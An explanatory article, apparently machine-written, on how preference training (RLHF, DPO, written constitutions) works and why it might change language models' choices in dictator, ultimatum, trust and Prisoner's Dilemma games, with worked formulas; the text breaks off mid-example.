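# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the strategic behaviour of chat models

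## What is a chat model, and what do economic games measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences between answers. People compare the model's answers, a separate network learns to score answers as those people would, and further training pushes the model toward high scores. In the early 2020s, AI companies adopted RLHF to turn systems that only continue a text into assistants that respond to requests, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4.

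The people who compare answers for RLHF seldom see moves in a game, yet models trained this way divide money, bargain, take risks and cooperate differently from models that were not. Researchers study these differences with short games that economists devised for human volunteers. To attribute a difference to RLHF, they need to compare the same model before and after the training, but many studies have tested only the model after it.

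### Base models and chat models

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any stretch of text it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a simple rule converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

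P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose that only two tokens matter and that their logits are 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the leading token has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 0.88, and raising it to 2 brings it down to 0.62. Near zero the leading token wins every draw, however small its lead.

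A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. A chat model has also been through post-training, which usually means imitating example answers and then RLHF or a related method. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, shows the difference with this prompt: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The base model GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, replied that "people went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

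GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction, since a web page with one such request may well contain a list of them. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A base model given the rules of a game may likewise continue with another rule, or with an exam question about the rules, so an experimenter has to arrange the text so that a move is the natural next token. Even then, the move is a prediction of how such a document would continue.

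### Games of sharing and trust

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. A player who cares only about their own money gives nothing. When the game is one-shot, meaning that the players meet only once, a gift cannot bring a later favour, so economists take it as a measure of altruism or concern for fairness. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the published experiments and found that 36% of dictators gave nothing and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money.

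That average depends on the options available as well as on the giver. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and found the results robust with one important exception: people give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player. Tests of language models often change the options too. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, offered three splits (generous, equal and stingy), so a model's answers do not translate directly into Engel's percentage.

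In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer very little. But in their meta-analysis, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) found that proposers offer 40% on average and responders reject 16% of offers. A rejection shows that someone will give up money to punish a split they consider unfair. Offers are harder to interpret because generosity and fear of rejection both raise them, so experimenters often also run the dictator game, in which the other player cannot reject the split.

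Small changes to the rules can alter what the game measures. In the version that Chan and colleagues used, a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share, but the proposer keeps theirs. Rejection therefore doesn't punish the proposer, and Chan and colleagues treat it as a sign of injured reputation.

In the trust game, a sender chooses how much of an initial sum to pass to a receiver. The experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the receiver chooses how much to return. With tripling, a sender who passes on all 10 of their points gives the receiver 30, and returning 15 leaves both better off than if the sender had passed on nothing. But a self-interested receiver keeps everything, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*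 reports that experiments around the world find intermediate levels of both, even when the players have no prospect of meeting again.

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount people sent varied significantly with the method of payment and with whether the other player was simulated. A baseline from games between people may therefore not apply to games in which one player is a program.

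### Social dilemmas and Nash equilibrium

In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses between keeping money and contributing it to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, regardless of who contributed. Suppose there are four players with 10 points each and the multiplier is 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 40 grows to 64 and each receives 16, compared with the 10 each would have if nobody contributed. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 30 grows to 48 and each player receives 12, so the contributors end with 12 and the free-rider with 22.

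Each point in the pot earns the group 1.6 points but returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so a player who wants the most points keeps everything, whatever the others do. Nobody contributing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If nobody else contributed, a player who put in 10 points would end with 4.

Contributions in this game measure how willing players are to bear a cost for the group. Human groups usually contribute something between nothing and everything they hold. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of public goods experiments reported that contributions start at roughly half of what players hold and decline as the rounds go on.

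The Prisoner's Dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players and two actions. The version below is from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues. The row player's points come first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A player gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (10 instead of 8) or defects (5 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The same problem arises whenever the temptation to defect alone (T) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (R), R exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (P), and P exceeds what a lone cooperator gets (S). Games of this kind, including the public goods game, are called social dilemmas.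 Researchers usually measure the cooperation rate, which is the share of decisions in which players choose the cooperative action.

### When the game repeats

Repeating the game changes the reasoning because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and both players use permanent retaliation, which means each cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round.

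Continued cooperation earns 8 points now, 8 in the next round if there is one, and so on, for an expected total of

8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ).

Defecting earns 10 now and, because the partner retaliates for good, 5 in every later round:

10 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation does at least as well as defection when 8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 8 ≥ 10 − 5δ, or **δ ≥ 0.4**. In the general notation, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). A player who defects gains 2 points once and loses 3 in each later round. At δ = 0.4, the expected number of later rounds is two-thirds, so the expected loss is also 2 points.

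The threat is credible because once both players defect, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. It is also the harshest threat possible, because a player who keeps defecting gets at least 5 a round whatever the partner does. So when δ is below 0.4, no strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round. Above 0.4, cooperation is possible but not certain, because permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at every value of δ.

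Human behaviour partly follows the theory. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared Prisoner's Dilemmas that had a random chance of another round with games of fixed length, and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism. When cooperation cannot be sustained in equilibrium, people cooperate less as they gain experience and end at low levels, as they do in one-shot games. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* concludes that cooperation arises with experience only if it can be sustained in equilibrium. The pooled experiments in their *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018) point to the same conclusion.

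The argument for cooperation fails when players know which round is last. Self-interested players defect in the last round because no later round can punish them. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn them anything later, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Many tests of language models use games with a known last round. Akata and colleagues, for example, told each model that it would play ten rounds. A model that always defects in such a game is playing the equilibrium strategy, so its low cooperation rate is weak evidence about how it would act in an open-ended relationship.

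### Risk aversion

Some economic tests, such as those that measure risk aversion, involve no other player. A risk-averse person prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. For example, they would choose 50 dollars over a coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing, and may accept less than 50 dollars to avoid the flip. The derivation of the 0.4 threshold ignored risk aversion because it compared only expected points.

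Buchanan and Foster measure risk aversion with choices between investments. One of their examples offers option A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (the typical spread around that return) of 10%, against option B, with 12% and 20%. They score each option as

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the chooser's aversion to risk. A positive β means risk aversion, zero means that only the expected return counts, and a negative β means a taste for risk. With the percentages as decimals, R is 0.0125 for A and 0.0544 for B. Option B offers 0.07 more in return for 0.0419 more in R, so a chooser takes the safer A only if β is above about 1.67. Many such menus, each with a different break-even point, narrow down the value of β that best fits a model's choices.

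### How a language model plays

The experimenter describes the game to the model in text. Akata and colleagues tell the model that it is playing a repeated game with another player, list the points each player gets for every combination of choices, and ask it to choose option J or option F. They use neutral letters because a word like "cooperate" could sway the answer by itself. After every round, the program adds both players' choices and scores to the prompt, which is the model's only record of the game so far. Human volunteers who played the same games earned a cent per point, but for the model the points are only numbers in the text.

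Other researchers present the game as a story, for example about two firms that could share patents. It is hard to do this without changing the game's incentives, and if they change, a model's answer may be a sensible response to a different game. Chan and colleagues had a language model write 400 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, and only 34% passed a check by human raters. Of the scenarios written by people, 58% passed, but the researchers had edited those.

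One way to read a model's choice is to have it answer. Akata and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and asked for a single token. This gives the most probable option but not its probability, so a model that assigns 51% to cooperation gives the same answer as one that assigns 99%. Repeated draws at a higher temperature show how often the model chooses each option, and Buchanan and Foster use them for commercial models whose logits are not available to outsiders. Sampling also matters for comparisons with people. Engel's 28.3% is an average over dictators who gave nothing and dictators who gave a lot, and a single most probable answer cannot reproduce that spread.

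The other way is to read the probabilities directly from the model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, end each prompt with the start of a structured answer, so that the next token has to fill a field labelled "decision". They then divide the probability of each permitted answer by the total for all permitted answers. If "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance would be 0.54/0.90, or 60%. The remaining 0.10 belongs to tokens that are not permitted answers. The ratio means little when that remainder is large, so Shapira and colleagues excluded any pair of models in which either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted answers.

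This method suits base models because it does not require a coherent reply, but it depends heavily on format. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the structured field with ordinary prose, the base models put so little probability on the permitted answers that the results were unusable. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside special markers that separate the user's words from the model's, while base models receive plain text. A difference between the two could therefore come from the markers instead of the training, so Shapira and colleagues repeated their comparison with both models in the same format.

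The order of the options can distort either kind of reading. Akata and colleagues dropped several smaller open models, among them versions of Falcon and Llama 2, because they picked the first option more than 95% of the time. Such a model would look like a committed cooperator or a committed defector depending on which option came first. Experimenters can detect this by swapping the order. Buchanan and Foster also estimate the effect of the first position separately, to avoid mistaking it for a preference. Their one-token format leaves no room for written reasoning. They compare the resulting choices to fast, associative judgement in people, and a model that works through the payoffs in writing before it answers may choose differently.

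## How do human preferences train a chat model?

OpenAI published far more about how it trained InstructGPT than it later did about GPT-4, so InstructGPT is the best example of RLHF to study. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers, then trained a second network to predict how people rank answers, and finally used that network's scores to train the first model further with reinforcement learning.

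### Learning a goal from comparisons

The method grew out of research on simulated robots and Atari games. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The rule that computes the reward is hard to write by hand for a goal such as doing a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the rule with human judgement. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict a reward from these choices, and ordinary reinforcement learning then maximised the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

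Comparisons have two advantages. A person can recognise a good backflip without being able to demonstrate one by controlling a robot's joints, and Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving them absolute scores. But when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the network learned only part of the goal, because it had seen only early play. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to very long rallies.

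*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. It also introduced a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, and InstructGPT kept this penalty.

### Step one: imitating demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose people who did well on a screening test of whether they noticed sensitive content and ranked answers much as the researchers did. The contractors wrote the example answers and later did the rankings, while reinforcement learning needed only prompts.

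| Step | What the contractors supplied | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 12,725 |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 |

The contractors also wrote most of the prompts for the first step, because few of OpenAI's customers at the time phrased their requests as instructions. Nearly all the later prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT.

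Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, just as base model training does, but on different text. At each position in an example answer, training raises the probability of the token the contractor wrote there. In this data an answer always follows a request, so the tuned model continues a request with an answer rather than more requests.

Imitation gives the model examples of good answers but none of answers to avoid. It also treats an error in a key fact much like an unusual adjective, since both are tokens that differ from the contractor's. Rankings show the model which of its own answers are better.

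### Step two: the reward model

In the second step, a contractor ranked four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so there are 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Most answers came from SFT models, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

Probably few of these rankings concerned anything like an economic game. About 46% of the customer prompts were requests to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas. None of OpenAI's ten categories covers games or negotiation, and only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts were requests for a moral judgement. OpenAI instructed contractors in writing to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness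 first in the final evaluations.

The reward model is a GPT-3 network with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its last layer produces a single score for an answer instead of a probability for every token. To connect scores with choices, OpenAI used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

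P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. This is the same arithmetic that converts logits into token probabilities at temperature 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

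Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all comparisons, where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. Suppose the network scores answer A one point above B. If the rater also preferred A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater preferred B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward each other and then past each other.

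The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time. In a test that split them into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72% accuracy and those of the group left out with 70%. The small drop suggests that the models learned preferences the contractors shared. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, so it treats every disagreement as random variation around a common opinion. If 60% of raters always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one,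 the reward model learns the same modest gap in favour of bluntness as it would if every rater were unsure and chose the blunt answer 60% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the contractors whose preferences they used. Of the 19 who answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. The researchers' own views also shaped the data, because they wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. They describe the result as alignment to a specific group of people and do not claim that it represents human values in general.

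### Step three: reinforcement learning

The model now generates answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores to update the model. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of an answer's tokens when the answer scores above that estimate and lowers it when the answer scores below. PPO also limits the size of each update. With OpenAI's setting of 0.2, there is no further gain from moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its earlier value.

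Each round of this training ends after one answer, so the model earns no reward for what the user does next or for how a negotiation turns out ten messages later. In a repeated game, the value of a move depends on how the partner responds to it. If InstructGPT's training affected how it plays such games, the effect came from raters' opinions of single answers, not from experience of the consequences.

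A long series of small updates can still carry the model far from where it started. That is risky because the reward model learned mostly from answers by SFT models, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different. OpenAI therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the score:

total reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the SFT model's probability of giving the same answer, and β sets the penalty's strength. OpenAI used β = 0.02. If the current model is ten times as likely as the SFT model to give an answer, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 0.046 points. The average of this logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models have identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

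Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension. Raising β a hundredfold, to 2, didn't restore the scores and sharply reduced the reward. OpenAI got better results by mixing in ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text. It trained the models it named InstructGPT this way, so comparing them with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of SFT, RLHF and some additional pretraining.

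### How much did people prefer the result?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Contractors preferred the largest model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Some of that advantage arose because GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and answers, contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

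The comparison with the SFT model is more informative about RLHF itself. InstructGPT's answers won about 73% of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, so the rankings and reinforcement learning added a good deal to imitation. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the SFT model in the evaluation was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning started from a separate checkpoint trained for two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in.

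Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. A short final stage of training can therefore change a model's answers a great deal, and the mathematics of the KL penalty helps to explain how.

### What the reward and the penalty produce together

The objective of the last step is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which for InstructGPT is the SFT model. For a single prompt, the training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

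J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. Without the penalty, the best solution would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. With it, the problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in an appendix. Start with a candidate that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β):

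π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z, a single number for the whole prompt, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the candidate:

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Now put this expression for r(y) into J(π). The terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

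The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So J is largest when π = π*, and the candidate is the solution.

For any two answers A and B, Z drops out and the solution becomes a rule about odds:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

Training multiplies the reference model's probability of giving each answer by a factor that rises with the answer's reward. An answer that the reference model never gives therefore remains impossible, however high its reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), includes a paper with Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley that interprets this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

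The size of β matters a lot. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and 73% of raters prefer A, so the score gap is 1.

| β | Factor applied to the odds of A | Probability of A at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | almost exactly 100% |

In this example, only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. At smaller values, the model nearly always gives the answer that most raters prefer. Even with a gap of 0.1, which means that raters prefer A just 52.5% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.02 gives A a probability of 99.3%.

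This matters for games because the reward model scores any text, including moves that no rater has judged. If "I cooperate" scores slightly higher than "I defect", training could turn an even split into almost constant cooperation. It could also remove the variety that human players show, as in the dictator game, where some give nothing and others give half. However, the formula describes only the end point of training, and InstructGPT may have remained well short of it because OpenAI stopped after 256,000 answers and mixed in pretraining text. Its training prompts also contained few games, so training on other prompts may have affected its moves more than any direct comparison of moves did.

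### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning from a reward model is awkward to run because PPO has to generate new answers throughout training and needs a reward model, a value function and a copy of the reference model alongside the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the solution above makes most of this unnecessary.

Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), begins with the equation that expresses the reward through π*. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains depends only on the probabilities of the tuned model and the reference model. DPO replaces π* with the model in training and minimises the average of

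loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the reward model's loss with β log[π/π_ref] in place of the score. The language model therefore acts as its own reward model, and training on the comparisons adjusts it directly.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The gap between the implied scores is then 0.14, which corresponds to a 53.5% preference, and the loss falls to 0.63. For a 73% preference, the odds of the preferred answer over the other have to change by a factor of about 22,000, as in the table. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed that weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

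In their tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

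PPO and DPO share an objective but can produce different models. PPO scores new answers as the model changes, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, usually with only one judgement on each. When a pair has only one judgement, widening the gap between its two answers always lowers the loss a little further, so the KL penalty restrains DPO less firmly than the derivation suggests. The Pong experiments also showed that training can go wrong when feedback covers only early behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on unfamiliar text and found that its summaries of news articles beat PPO's. These early results are encouraging, but they leave open how well DPO works on unfamiliar text in general, which for most chat models includes economic games.

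People have since come to use these names loosely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as part of a larger family of methods that includes DPO, and notes that people often use "RLHF" for several overlapping methods. A paper that attributes a model's generosity to RLHF may therefore describe a model that was never trained by reinforcement learning from a reward model.

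### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 was first trained to predict the next token and then trained with RLHF. It omits the model's size, the computation used to train it, how the datasets were built and the details of the training method. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people compared answers, what instructions they followed, how strong the KL penalty was or whether any of the prompts involved bargaining or games.

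The GPT-4 Technical Report describes one addition to InstructGPT's training method: rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that classify answers according to a rubric written by people. OpenAI added them after finding that RLHF models sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests, partly because its instructions to raters had been too vague. A rubric might list four categories: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, an answer with forbidden content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. GPT-4's reward thus came partly from human comparisons and partly from written rules that another model applied.

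OpenAI also compared GPT-4 before and after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average, which suggests the knowledge came from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF greatly improved its score. Raters also preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, but those two models differ in much more than their post-training.

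For games, the most relevant comparison between the base model and the post-trained model is their calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. OpenAI measured this on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Researchers who study games often use token probabilities in the same way to determine a model's choice. A chat model's 95% on one move may therefore reflect a general change in how it distributes probability rather than a strong preference for that move.

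OpenAI compared the base model only with the finished one, so the result doesn't show which part of post-training caused the change. A clue comes from InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues gave their models pairs of sentences that differed only in a gendered pronoun and measured how evenly each model split its probability between the two. The score runs from 0 bits for complete certainty to 1 bit for an even split.

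| 175-billion-parameter model | No instruction | Told to be respectful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.735 | 0.796 |
| SFT | 0.503 | 0.479 |
| PPO | 0.618 | 0.527 |
| PPO with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 0.737 | 0.696 |

The SFT model was the most certain of the four, although it was trained without a reward. The pretraining text removed the effect entirely for plain prompts and partly for prompts with an instruction. These figures show that greater certainty in a chat model is not by itself a sign of RLHF, though a choice between two pronouns is too narrow a test to establish what happened inside GPT-4.

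### AI feedback and written principles

The rule-based reward models were an early commercial use of a now more widespread method, in which a developer shows a language model two answers and a written principle, asks which answer fits the principle better, and records the reply as a comparison. The Bradley-Terry formula, PPO and DPO work the same whether a person or a program made the choice. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a way to produce preference data on particular qualities, such as harmlessness, for which people write only the rubric.

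Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a version of this method called Constitutional AI since 2023. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Anthropic overhauls Claude’s Constitution with new safety ethics principles* that co-founder Jared Kaplan described the original version as a way for an AI to oversee its own behaviour using a written list of principles. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic published that list in May 2023 and later replaced it because Claude had difficulty applying the instructions to new situations.

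The replacement constitution appeared in January 2026 and runs to about 80 pages. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute limits such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

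Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses the document to generate training data: conversations to which the document is relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The conversations and answers can serve as demonstrations, like those that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT, and the rankings can replace the contractors' rankings. People still decide what the model should value by writing and revising the document, but a model applies it to far more cases than they could read.

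How a model was trained affects where researchers should look for an explanation of its behaviour in games. When a model shares money generously, the cause may be the habits of a few dozen raters if it was trained only on human comparisons, or a sentence about fairness that its developer deliberately chose if it was trained with written principles. An experiment that tests only the finished model can't distinguish between these causes.

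### A recipe that outsiders can rerun

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, offers a way around this problem because its developers released the data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, for both an ordinary chat version called Instruct and a reasoning version called Think. For the Think models, the preference stage uses Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as preferred, so no person has to compare them.

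The datasets have also grown. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe for its own experiments, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. InstructGPT's SFT stage used fewer than 13,000 examples. The largest chat source in the Olmo data is WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, with about 302,000 SFT examples and 30,000 DPO pairs. Mathematics and precise instruction-following make up large parts of the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* omits the final stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, so its post-trained models have had less training than the released Olmo 3 models.

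*WildTrace* (2026) shows how outsiders can study the stages of the training recipe separately. It ran SFT on the 7-billion-parameter base model, DPO on the released SFT checkpoint, and reinforcement learning on the released DPO checkpoint. The last stage used GRPO, a relative of PPO that generates a group of answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This comparison replaces PPO's value function.

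*WildTrace* aims to detect which texts a model was trained on, but the checkpoints it uses also suit experiments with games. A researcher can give the same Prisoner's Dilemma to the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model and the final model, and see at which stage the cooperation rate changes. Outsiders can't run this test on GPT-4 because OpenAI has not released its intermediate checkpoints.

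## Why would preference tuning change choices in a game?

OpenAI's contractors must have ranked few answers that involved a game, so their preferences could affect a model's moves only indirectly. This could happen in at least four ways.

In theory, preference tuning shifts probability toward the answers that the reward model scores highest, so a model that used to vary its moves may settle on one. Raters also reward agreeable, fair-sounding text, and the model may carry that habit over to its actions. Tuning may also favour the answer that an economics textbook calls correct, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is defection. Finally, a chat model has learned to do what the prompt asks, so it may maximise its points because the prompt tells it to.

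| | Dictator game, no stated goal | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, no stated goal | Either game, told to maximise points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentration** | Nearly the same gift every time | Nearly the same move every time | Nearly the same choice every time |
| **Approval** | Equal split | Cooperate | Some generosity remains |
| **Textbook answers** | Give nothing | Defect | Give nothing, defect |
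| **Literal instruction-following** | No particular change | No particular change | Give nothing, defect |

Concentration affects how consistently a model makes its most likely move, but something else must determine which move that is. The approval and textbook-answer explanations predict opposite moves in one-shot games, so those games are a good test. An open-ended repeated game is a poorer test because mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium there, so cooperation can fit both explanations.

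### A dictator game before and after tuning

An invented example shows how concentration works. Suppose that before preference tuning, a model gives away 0, 20, 50 or 100% of the money with probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.10. Its average gift is 30%, close to the 28.3% that Engel found for people. Suppose also that the reward model scores these choices 0, 0.5, 2 and 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling gives these results.

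| Share given | Reward | Before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 35% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 25% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 30% | 68.2% | 90.3% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| **Average gift** | | **30%** | **45%** | **50%** |

At β = 1, the four products are 0.35, 0.41, 2.22 and 0.27. They add up to 3.25, and 2.22/3.25 is 68%.

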